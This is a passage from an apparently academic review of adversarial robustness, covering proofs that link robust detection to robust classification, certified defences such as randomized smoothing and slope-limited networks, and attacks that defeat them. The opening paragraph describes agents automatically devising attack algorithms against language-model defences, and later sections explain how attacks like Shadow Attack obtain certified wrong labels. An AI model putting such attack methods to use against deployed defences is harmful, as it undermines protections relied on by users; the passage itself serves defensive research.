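Researchers were also using agents to design attacks on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper on defences for these models, points out that simple algorithms had long been much better than people at finding adversarial images, once a person had written the right code. For language models, it reports that human experts routinely beat automated attacks. A few months later, agents in *Claudini* (2026) searched for new attack algorithms without human involvement and devised some that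 outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *Claudini* proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for any new defence.

The 2020 argument still holds for a fixed tool like AutoAttack, since a designer can always build a defence that stops a known attack, but it doesn't rule out an agent that changes its attack to suit the defence. Running an agent in the March 2025 experiments cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so the designers of a new detector could afford to try many agents before publishing. If every agent failed, they would still have only an upper limit on the detector's worst-case performance.

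## Proofs that link robust detection to robust classification

A proof can cover every change up to a stated size, while a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved two theorems that connect detectors with classifiers that must label every input. The first turns a detector that resists all changes up to size ε into a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2. The second does the reverse, and the detector it produces is a test of label stability. Both constructions may take an impractical amount of computing time. Their main use is to show when a stability test is reliable and whether a published detection result is believable.

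### Robust risk with and without a reject option

The robust risk of a classifier f at distance ε is the chance that some change of size ε or less gives a random input the wrong label. For an input x with true label y, it is

P( f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ),

where d is the distance in use. The attacker may also leave the input alone, so an ordinary mistake on a clean input counts as a failure.

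A detector g returns either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. Its robust risk with detection is

P( g(x) ≠ y, or g(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ).

Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would have zero risk. Robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus this risk. Suppose a detector is given 100 clean images, rejects 6 and mislabels 4. If an attacker can get a wrong label accepted for 15 of the other 90, the risk is 25% and the robust accuracy with detection is 75%.

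The definition is lenient toward detectors because rejecting an altered input never counts as an error, even if the alteration is only a little camera noise.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose g is robust with detection at distance ε on most inputs. Tramèr's classifier handles a possibly altered input x̂ as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g accepts it, return g's label.
2. If g rejects it, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and return the label of that point.
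3. If no such point exists, return a random label.

To see why this works, take a clean input x on which g is robust at ε, and suppose an attacker moves it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If g accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may find some other accepted point x′ instead, but

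d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so g's label for x′ is also y. The new classifier is therefore right everywhere within ε/2 of x. Its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's risk at ε, and it is at least as accurate on clean inputs, because it repeats every label that g gives.

A small example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Let inputs be single numbers, with two benign inputs: 0, which has label A, and 1, which has label B. A detector accepts everything up to 0.05 as A and everything from 0.95 as B, and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 0.9 because a change of up to 0.9 cannot move either benign input into the range accepted as the other label. The new classifier searches within ε/2 = 0.45 of its input. If an attacker moves 0 to 0.45, the search covers 0 to 0.9, finds accepted points only near 0, and returns A. If the attacker moves 0 to 0.5, the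 search covers 0.05 to 0.95 and finds both labels, so the classifier could go wrong, but the theorem guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.45.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that only 000 and 111 are valid messages. One or two flipped bits always produce an invalid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can also correct one error by choosing the nearest valid message, which turns 001 back into 000. But two errors can turn 000 into 110, and the receiver would then wrongly choose 111. In Tramèr's analogy, clean images are the valid messages and the size of the attacker's change is the number of errors.

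### From a classifier to a detector

The proof in the opposite direction builds a detector from a classifier f whose robust risk at ε/2 is β. The detector computes f(x̂) and searches for a point within ε/2 of x̂ that f labels differently. If such a point exists, the detector rejects x̂. Otherwise f is locally robust at x̂, and the detector returns f(x̂).

The proof uses the midpoint between the clean input and the altered one. Suppose f gives the correct label y to every point within ε/2 of a clean input x. The detector accepts x because its search finds no other label. Suppose an attacker then moves x by at most ε to x̂, and the detector also accepts x̂. The midpoint m lies within ε/2 of both x and x̂. Since f is robust at x, f(m) = y. Since the detector accepted x̂, f(m) = f(x̂). So f(x̂) = y, and the detector returns the correct label.

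If two points have different labels, and each label is stable within ε/2, the points must be more than ε apart. Otherwise their neighbourhoods would overlap, and the points in the overlap would need two labels.

The robust risk with detection at ε is at most β. Unlike the first construction, this one can reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because the detector rejects every clean input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. The detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr considered, trained without extra data, had a robust accuracy of about 79% at an L∞ distance of 4/255. If that figure is right, the resulting detector would be robust on at least 79% of images at 8/255, but it would reject or mislabel the other 21% even when they are unperturbed.

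Tramèr states this theorem for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two images, which some distances don't always provide. If two images differ in three pixels, every other image differs from at least one of them in two or more pixels. The proof therefore fails for L0 with ε = 3, where the search covers changes to only one pixel, but it works for ε = 4. L2 and L∞ always have midpoints. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) defines the required property for any set of allowed changes. A set has a "half" if two successive changes from some smaller set reach exactly the same points as one change from the full set.

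### When a stable label is reliable

The midpoint argument gives a condition under which a stability test can be trusted. Suppose the classifier labels a benign input correctly and keeps that label everywhere within a distance r. Then no change of size 2r or less can produce an input whose label is both wrong and stable within r. This holds even if the attacker knows about the detector, because the proof doesn't depend on how they search. In the flat boundary model, an attacker had to move an input more than twice its boundary distance to make the wrong label as stable as the original one. The theorem extends this to boundaries of any shape.

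A threshold set using only benign inputs fits this condition well. Suppose a defender could measure boundary distances exactly, and 90% of benign inputs had a correct label and a boundary distance above r. If the defender rejected every input with a boundary distance of r or less, the false alarm rate would be at most 10%, and no change of size 2r or less could get a wrong label accepted for that 90%. The defender would need no adversarial examples and no knowledge of the attack. How large r can be depends on the classifier.

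For ordinary classifiers, r is too small for the attack limits that researchers use. With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack of Zhao and colleagues needed an average L2 change of 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 on MNIST. Their limits for adaptive attacks were 1.6 and 8.4, so an exact stability test would have to check half those distances, 0.8 and 4.2. Since the average change on CIFAR-10 was 0.41, at most 51% of the images needed more than 0.8, and the exact test would reject at least 49% of these benign images. By the same reasoning, it would reject at least 59% of the MNIST images. The true shares are probably much higher. A defender who checks a smaller distance will keep more benign inputs but lose the guarantee at those limits.

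The guarantee also requires a search that always finds a different label if there is one nearby. Noise tests and attacks used as probes can both miss one, and the detector then accepts an input it should reject. A certificate doesn't have this problem, because its only possible error is failing to confirm a label that is stable.

### Checking fourteen published detectors

Tramèr's first theorem also lets readers check detection results against the larger body of research on robust classifiers. Suppose a paper claimed that a CIFAR-10 detector has 90% robust accuracy with detection at an L∞ distance of 8/255. If so, the theorem implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 also exists, although it may be very slow. The detector sounds less remarkable than the classifier, which readers would doubt because the best one known scored about 79%.

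Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. Many of the original papers gave only separate error rates, which Tramèr combined using the bound

robust risk with detection ≤ false alarm rate + miss rate + clean error,

where the miss rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector accepts. The sum can count one image more than once, so the true risk may be lower. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% against their own adaptive attack and a clean error of 5%, with L2 changes of up to 4.0. Its robust accuracy with detection would then be at least 56%. The theorem turns this into a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at 2.0, where the best real classifier scored 10%.

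The table shows nine of the comparisons. They include Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector and several that other researchers have since defeated with adaptive attacks:

| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε | Reference classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
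| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

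For 12 of the 14 detectors, at least one result implied a classifier more robust than the reference. Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the best classifiers then known, but the margin varied from 2 percentage points for Yu and colleagues to 74 for Raghuram and colleagues on MNIST. The reference scores come from attacks on real classifiers, so any error in them overstates robustness. The implied improvements would then be larger, and even less likely.

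The check can identify implausible results, but a result that passes may still be wrong. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that passed, and an adaptive attack later reduced its detection rate to 0%.

Some of the original papers also claimed less than the table suggests. Most had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the measured miss rates as if they held for every possible change. A detector that catches only certain published attacks doesn't imply a robust classifier. The comparison shows that those miss rates are unlikely to hold in the worst case, though a reader might otherwise assume they do.

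Certified defences, by contrast, have robustness figures that come with proofs. The certified classifier that Tramèr used had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, so the theorem implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues had built a practical certified detector that reached 37% at that distance. At 16/255, the theorem implied 33% and their detector reached 32%. Tramèr cautions that slow methods can probably certify more than fast ones, so a certified detector that beat the implied figure would not have been very surprising. Still, the close match suggests that a reject option roughly doubled the size of change that a system could withstand with the methods of the time.

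### Applying the check to Attack as Defense

Attack as Defense was not one of the 14 detectors, but Zhao and colleagues' adaptive experiments provide most of the numbers needed for the same calculation. Their other MNIST classifiers mislabelled between 1% and 2% of clean test images, so the table uses an assumed error of 2%. They don't report the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier's clean error, written e here.

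| | MNIST, detector alone | MNIST, with autoencoder | CIFAR-10, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 limit | 8.4 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Highest attack success | about 3% | 0% | 3% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10%, plus the autoencoder's own | 10% |
| Clean error | 2% | 2% | e |
| Implied robust accuracy | 85% at 4.2 | up to 88% at 4.2 | 87% − e at 0.8 |
| Tramèr's reference classifiers | 72% at 2.1, 0% at 4.45 | 72% at 2.1, 0% at 4.45 | 66% at 0.85 |

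The MNIST result is implausible as a worst-case claim. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the distance grows, so the reference classifiers would score at most 72% at a distance of 4.2, and probably close to 0%, whereas the implied classifier would score about 85%.

A more direct objection is that a limit of 8.4 would probably let an attacker replace many images with genuine pictures of other digits. Tramèr points out that the distance from an MNIST image to the closest picture of a different digit is on average much smaller than 8.9, the limit that Raghuram and colleagues used, and 8.4 is only 6% below that. A detector that accepts the replacement and labels it correctly, as it should when the picture is benign, gives the wrong answer for the original image.

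Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, use this kind of conflict to limit the robust accuracy of any possible classifier. Suppose two images from different classes can both be changed, within the allowed distance, into the same third image. A classifier can't give that image both labels, so its chances of being right on the two originals under attack add up to at most 1. With three equally common images from three classes, the best possible robust accuracy is 1/2 if each pair can be changed into a common image but all three can't, and 1/3 if all three can. For a whole dataset, Dai and colleagues list the conflicts and use linear programming to find the best robust accuracy those conflicts allow.

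This limit applies however much computing time a classifier uses. Tramèr's first theorem implies that a limit on classifiers at distance r is also a limit on detectors at 2r, so no detector can exceed it. Dai and colleagues also found that adversarially trained classifiers fall well short of the optimum when there are many classes, so a result can be far better than that of any known classifier and still be possible.

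The MNIST result is easier to believe if it is applied only to changes as large as those the attack made, which never reached the maximum allowed. Zhao and colleagues' example images needed changes about twice as large at κ = 20 as at κ = 0, and on another MNIST classifier the average at κ = 0 was 1.71. If the largest changes were about 3.4, twice that average, the result would imply a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 1.7. That is better than 72% at 2.1, but not absurdly so. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about changes between 3.4 and 8.4.

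On CIFAR-10, the implied robust accuracy depends on e, the share of clean images the classifier mislabels. If e is 13%, for example, the implied robust accuracy at 0.8 is 74%, compared with 66% for the reference classifier at 0.85. The two would be equal only if e were 21%. The reference score dates from Tramèr's 2022 paper and excludes classifiers trained on extra data, so a newer classifier could well have closed the 8-point gap. The CIFAR-10 result is much more plausible than the MNIST one for this reason, and also because adversarial training had already made the classifier more robust, as the theorem requires.

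### What the theorems leave open

This check on published results assumes that unlimited computing time would not make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is true. Both constructions rely on a search that is a hard optimisation problem for a neural network, so neither directly gives a practical method. But neither needs more training data, because each uses an existing model and adds computation only when an input arrives. So if data are the main obstacle to robustness, a slow robust classifier should be about as hard to build as a fast one.

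Tramèr gives two reasons to think that the obstacle is data rather than computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one artificial task, training a more robust classifier takes more examples, however much computing power is available. And adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images. However, researchers have constructed unusual tasks for which robust classifiers exist but no efficient algorithm can learn them. Tramèr doubts that these tasks resemble ordinary image recognition, since people seem to recognize images robustly and quickly.

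Limits that hold for classifiers regardless of computing time carry over to detectors. For some tasks, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with good clean accuracy must have a high robust risk at some distance ε. A detector with equally good clean accuracy must then have at least that much robust risk at distance 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives this distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.

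Both theorems also require a proper distance. Some attackers place a visible patch anywhere on an image, and researchers usually measure the size of this attack by the patch's area. Two small patches in different corners don't add up to one patch of twice the area, so the step in the first proof that combines two changes of size ε/2 fails. Detecting patches might therefore be much easier than classifying patched images correctly.

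The theorems also assume that the defender fixes the classifier before seeing the attacked inputs. Palumbo and colleagues study a transductive defender, who sees the test inputs, some of them altered, before choosing a classifier, and who can reject inputs. In the simplest case, their theorem requires a family of classifiers that includes one with no errors under changes up to 2ε/3. An earlier theorem for transductive defenders who couldn't reject inputs required one with no errors under changes up to 2ε. For the same data, adding rejection therefore triples the size of change that the theory can cover.

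Their proof repeats the midpoint argument but divides the path into thirds. If an attacker moves x to z, at most ε away, let q be the point one third of the way along. Suppose the classifier is correct at q and stable within ε/3 of it, and the detector accepts only inputs that are stable within ε/3. The point halfway between q and z is within ε/3 of both, so if the detector accepts z, then z must have the same label as q, which is correct. But the defender sees z and not x or q, so they must look for a classifier that is stable around every point where q might be, and there may not be one.

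The practical version of this method had a robust accuracy with rejection of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier that couldn't reject inputs. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover transductive defenders, but the result would pass the same check because it corresponds to a robust accuracy of 73.9% at 4/255, below the 79% that an ordinary classifier had already reached.

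Finally, the theorems don't cover attackers with limited skill or computing power. Robust risk counts every harmful change that exists, even if nobody could find it, so a detector could have high robust risk and still stop every attack that people can carry out.

### Detection and mitigation with limited computing power

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) considers attackers with limited resources. A trainer builds a model f and gives it to an attacker, who returns one or more inputs of any kind, with no limit on distance. Both sides have limited computing time, and the trainer sees more examples of the task than the attacker does.

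A defence by detection must flag an input whenever f's answer is wrong. A defence by mitigation computes its own answer, possibly using fresh examples, and must either answer correctly or flag the input. Neither may flag ordinary inputs more than rarely.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for classification, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender returns the classifier f's answer along with the detector's flag. To go the other way, the defender runs the mitigator and flags the input if the mitigator flags it or disagrees with f. Each input has only one correct label, so if f is wrong and the mitigator is right, they must disagree. They usually agree on ordinary inputs: if f is wrong on 5% of them and the mitigator on 3%, they disagree on at most 8%.

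Gluch and Goldwasser present these conversions as an improvement on Tramèr's result because they are fast and don't halve the distance. But their mitigator may refuse to answer, whereas Tramèr's classifier must label every input, so their result is not a fast version of Tramèr's first theorem.

Their result describes the kind of conversion used in a common design, which rejects an image when a vote over nearby points disagrees with the classifier. This design is safe only if the vote is almost always right when the classifier is wrong, and attacks such as OptMargin violate that condition.

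The equivalence fails for some generative tasks, where one input can have many valid answers. Two correct systems may give different answers, so disagreement no longer indicates an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming certain cryptographic tools exist. These include encryption that allows computation on hidden data, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can forge.

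Every question in this task has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to roughly level K. The attacker asks it an easy question, then feeds each answer back as the next question. If K is 10,000, about 200 rounds are enough to reach a question the model can't answer. The attacker encrypts this question to hide its level, and a detector can't distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted question. A mitigator can still answer it using about √K fresh examples, on the order of 100 here, without knowing whether the question came from an attacker.

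Gluch and Goldwasser designed this task for the proof, and it doesn't resemble ordinary text or image generation. The proof rules out a general equivalence between detection and mitigation for generative systems, but it doesn't show how often one is possible without the other in practice.

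## Classifiers that refuse to answer where their label is not locally robust

If a classifier gives a benign input the right label everywhere within a distance r, a stability test can guarantee protection against changes of up to 2r. For ordinary classifiers r is too small to be useful, but a defender can train a network to keep its labels constant over a larger distance and reject any input near which the label still changes. This training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and rejecting inputs loses further correct answers. The designs below differ mainly in whether they check the area around an input by limiting how fast the outputs can change, by voting under noise, or by running an attack.

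### A reject class based on the network's slope

No useful classifier can be locally robust at every input, so Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (*Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, 2021) add a reject class, written ⊥. They call a classifier globally robust at ε if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, unless the classifier rejects at least one of them. A strip of rejected inputs at least ε wide then separates every pair of classes.

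Let yᵢ be the logit of class i, let j be the predicted class, and let Kᵢ be an upper limit on how fast logit i can change per unit of distance. The reject class gets the logit

y_⊥ = max [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε ], taken over every class i other than j.

The reject logit covers the worst case, in which a rival class's logit rises and the predicted class's logit falls as fast as the limits allow over a distance ε. If yⱼ is larger than the reject logit, no rival can overtake it within ε, and the network returns label j. Otherwise it rejects the input. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and every K is 10. With ε = 0.05, the reject logit is 3 + (10 + 10) × 0.05 = 4, which is less than 5, so the network answers. With ε = 0.15, the reject logit is 6, so the network rejects the input.

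CLEVER uses the same relation but estimates the slope by sampling, so it can overstate the safe distance. Leino and colleagues calculate the most that each layer can stretch a distance and multiply these factors, which gives a true upper limit on the slope of the whole network. The limit holds for all inputs, so they compute it once after training, and checking a new input takes almost no extra time.

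The calculated limit on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's slope was about 12 million, so even a lead of 10 logits would certify a distance of less than a millionth. Training with ⊥ as an extra class lowered the limit to 15.8. ⊥ is never the right answer, so the loss rises whenever the network is too steep to certify a correct label. An optimiser found places where the trained network's slope reached 11.0, so the calculated limit was not very loose.

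The table gives L2 distances. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network both labels correctly and certifies, and it was 0% for every ordinary network.

| Dataset and distance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Clean accuracy, trained for robustness | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
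| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 0.14 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

These clean accuracies ignore the reject class. A CIFAR-10 system that can reject inputs returns the right label for only 58.4% of clean images, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. But for the images in that 58.4%, no change of up to 0.28 can make the system return a wrong label. This limit is below 0.41, the average change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on one ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

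Leino and colleagues proved that if a classifier's local limits certify a finite set of points, some other classifier can certify the same points with one global limit. The proof doesn't show that training will find that classifier. A network can also be much flatter around typical images than its global limit allows. In their CIFAR-10 network, the average slope they found near test images was only 3.7, so a tighter local limit might certify more images.

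### Voting under Gaussian noise

Region-based classification takes a vote over random points near the input but offers no guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved one for votes under Gaussian noise. They start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. If f gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then g's label is constant within an L2 distance of

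R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the defender also knows that no other label has a share above q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how close an ordinary classifier's nearest error is, assuming a flat boundary. Smoothing doesn't need that assumption, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Among base classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the copies, that share falls fastest as the input moves when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. After a move of length δ, the label's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which stays above half as long as δ is less than R. The guarantee applies to g but not to f, which may be as fragile as before.

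The exact value of p is unknown for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. With σ = 0.5, the procedure might go as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label, say "panda", as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies. Suppose it labels 90,000 of them "panda".
3. Calculate a lower limit for p, using a method that gives too high a value at most 0.1% of the time. Here the limit is 0.897.
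4. If the limit is above 0.5, return "panda" with the radius 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.897) = 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63. Otherwise abstain.

Other vote shares give these results:

| Copies labelled "panda" | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50.3% | 0.498 | None (abstain) |
| 60% | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 99% | 0.989 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0.99993 | 1.9 |

A smaller sample gives a smaller radius. If 900 of 1,000 copies were labelled "panda", the lower limit would be 0.867 and the radius 0.56.

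The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194. A network trained only on clean photographs has never seen images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy ones. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, which lowers clean accuracy. These were their best ImageNet results at each radius:

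| L2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, but a defender who needs only a label can use far fewer copies and abstain when the top two labels are too close to tell which is really ahead. A vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. With σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of ImageNet test images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

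A label can win the vote clearly and still have a small radius, so abstaining on close votes doesn't provide the guarantee of a stability test. To get that guarantee, the defender has to compute the radius and reject any input whose radius is below r. With r = 0.5, the ImageNet system would return the right label for 49% of clean images. Apart from the small chance of a false certificate, no change of up to 1.0 to those images could get a wrong label accepted. Without rejection, certified accuracy at 1.0 was 37%.

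On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues found that smoothing certified 64.2% of images at a distance of 0.14, while their own network certified 58.4%. But smoothing took more than ten hours to certify the 10,000 test images, and their network took 0.4 seconds. Up to 0.1% of the certificates from smoothing could also be wrong because of sampling error, which doesn't affect their network's certificates.

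### Searching for another label

A defender can also skip the proof and search for a different label with an attack. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, do this with a classifier that has had adversarial training. They call the method consistent prediction-based rejection. Given an input x, the detector runs m steps of PGD to raise the loss of the label f(x), staying within a distance r of x. If T(x) is the point where PGD ends, the system returns

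f(x) if f(T(x)) = f(x), and ⊥ otherwise.

This method is close to Attack as Defense, but it uses a fixed number of steps and a classifier trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used ten steps and an L∞ radius of 0.0055, or 1.4/255. They chose the radius so that the system rejects about 5% of the benign validation images that the classifier labels correctly.

Even a radius as small as 1.4/255 limits an attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255. If the search always found a different label when one existed within that radius, the system would accept a wrong label only where the classifier gave that same label everywhere within 1.4/255 of the input. Moving the input 1.4/255 back towards the original image would then leave the label wrong, at most 6.6/255 from the original. So the system would be at least as robust at 8/255 as the classifier alone is at 6.6/255.

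The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. The last two columns give robust accuracy with detection at two L∞ limits, and training used only the smaller one.

| System | Clean images labelled correctly | Clean images rejected | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 84.8% | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| With rejection of low-confidence inputs | 78.8% | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| With consistent-prediction rejection | 80.5% | 9.6% | 56.7% | 17.1% |

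Testing stability worked better than testing confidence and rejected fewer clean images. The classifier would have mislabelled more than half of the clean images this test rejected. The gain was largest on MNIST, where adversarial training used a limit of 0.3 and the detector's radius was 0.1. Against attacks with a limit of 0.4, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 90.4% because, as argued above, such attacks have to find a mistake within 0.3, where the classifier had been trained to resist them.

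Chen and colleagues designed attacks for this detector. The strongest searches for an input that gets the same wrong label, with high confidence, both before and after the detector's search. To get gradients through the detector's search, it uses backward pass differentiable approximation, treating T(x) as equal to x. For the first adversarially trained CIFAR-10 system, robust accuracy was 60.7% under AutoAttack alone, 57.4% under the new attack, and 56.7% under all the attacks together. A better attack could lower the figure further, but the result passes Tramèr's plausibility check because 56.7% is well below the 79% that a real classifier had reached at 4/255.

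Robust accuracy with detection penalizes rejections only lightly, so it can hide how easily an attacker can force a refusal. One earlier MNIST detector scored 75.5% on this measure when changes were limited to 0.4, but Chen and colleagues could make it refuse to answer on 99.3% of test images with changes of 0.02 or less. When their own method was used on one MNIST classifier, an attacker allowed changes of up to 0.3 could still cause a rejection or a mistake on 99.6% of images. If each refusal hands control back to a driver, an attacker may be able to do harm just by forcing refusals.

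### Proofs and failed searches

Proving that no nearby input gets a different label is much harder than searching for one and failing to find it. For example, on the globally robust CIFAR-10 network, PGD found no error for 69.2% of images, but the slope limit certified only 58.4%. The network's true robust accuracy lies between these figures. The images in the 10.8-point gap may have nearby errors that PGD missed, or they may be stable but too hard to certify with this limit.

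A detector that relies on certificates would reject all of that 10.8%, while one that relies on PGD would accept it all. An attacker can exploit PGD by looking for inputs where it gets stuck, but a valid slope limit holds whatever input the attacker chooses.

Some verification programs can settle such cases by checking every possibility, given enough time. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues noted that none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values, and that even those networks needed special training that limited what they could learn.

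### Certificates for wrong labels

A certificate proves that the label is constant near an image, but the label can still be wrong. The classifier may have mislabelled the image before anyone tampered with it, or an attacker may have moved the image far into the wrong class, and the midpoint theorem covers neither case.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced wrong labels with large certificates by changing images by more than the assumed distance. Their Shadow Attack penalises changes that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, shift the overall colour balance, or affect red, green and blue differently, but it sets no fixed limit on their L2 or L∞ size. The changes often form a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas that is numerically large but hard to notice. To defeat smoothing, the attack raises the average probability of a wrong class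 over 400 noisy copies, so that most votes go to that class.

The main version succeeded on every validation image that the smoothed classifier didn't abstain on. These are the average certified radii:

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
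| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their adversarial images had larger radii on average than natural ones in all these settings. Their figures show this for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet only at σ = 0.25, where the difference is tiny. To save computing time, they tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

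The certificates remain mathematically valid. If an original image has a correct label with a radius of 0.47 and its altered copy has a wrong label with a radius of 0.65, the two must be at least 1.12 apart. A defender who assumed attackers would stay within a smaller distance would be wrong. Rejecting inputs with small radii wouldn't help on CIFAR-10, because the altered images there looked more stable than the natural ones.

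The attack also worked on networks that certify labels against L∞ changes by tracking the range of values each layer can produce. For the larger CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 8/255, an average of 33% of the altered images got a certified wrong label, while only 29% of natural images got a certified correct label.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made slope limits practical for much larger networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds most of each layer from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. No layer can stretch a distance, so the limit for the whole network is 1, however many layers it has. For a two-class classifier with a single output score and a boundary at zero, the size of the score is a certified distance.

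Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from getting bigger. Hu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters and found that accuracy kept improving with size. On ImageNet, they raised certified accuracy at an L2 distance of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks with slope limits. They also report the highest clean and certified accuracy for this approach on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

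*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains for L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. On CIFAR-10, its method had a certified accuracy of 84.3% at a distance of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for an earlier smoothing method with uniform noise. These figures aren't comparable with L2 results, because an L1 limit allows fewer changes than an L2 limit of the same size. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L1 change of 3.0 moves each value by about 0.001.

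The new method is also nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, because it estimates the effect of noise from a locally linear approximation of the network. A radius calculated this way is guaranteed for the real network only if the approximation's error has a proven limit. These radii therefore need more scrutiny than those calculated from a slope limit or a vote count.

### Variation between training seeds

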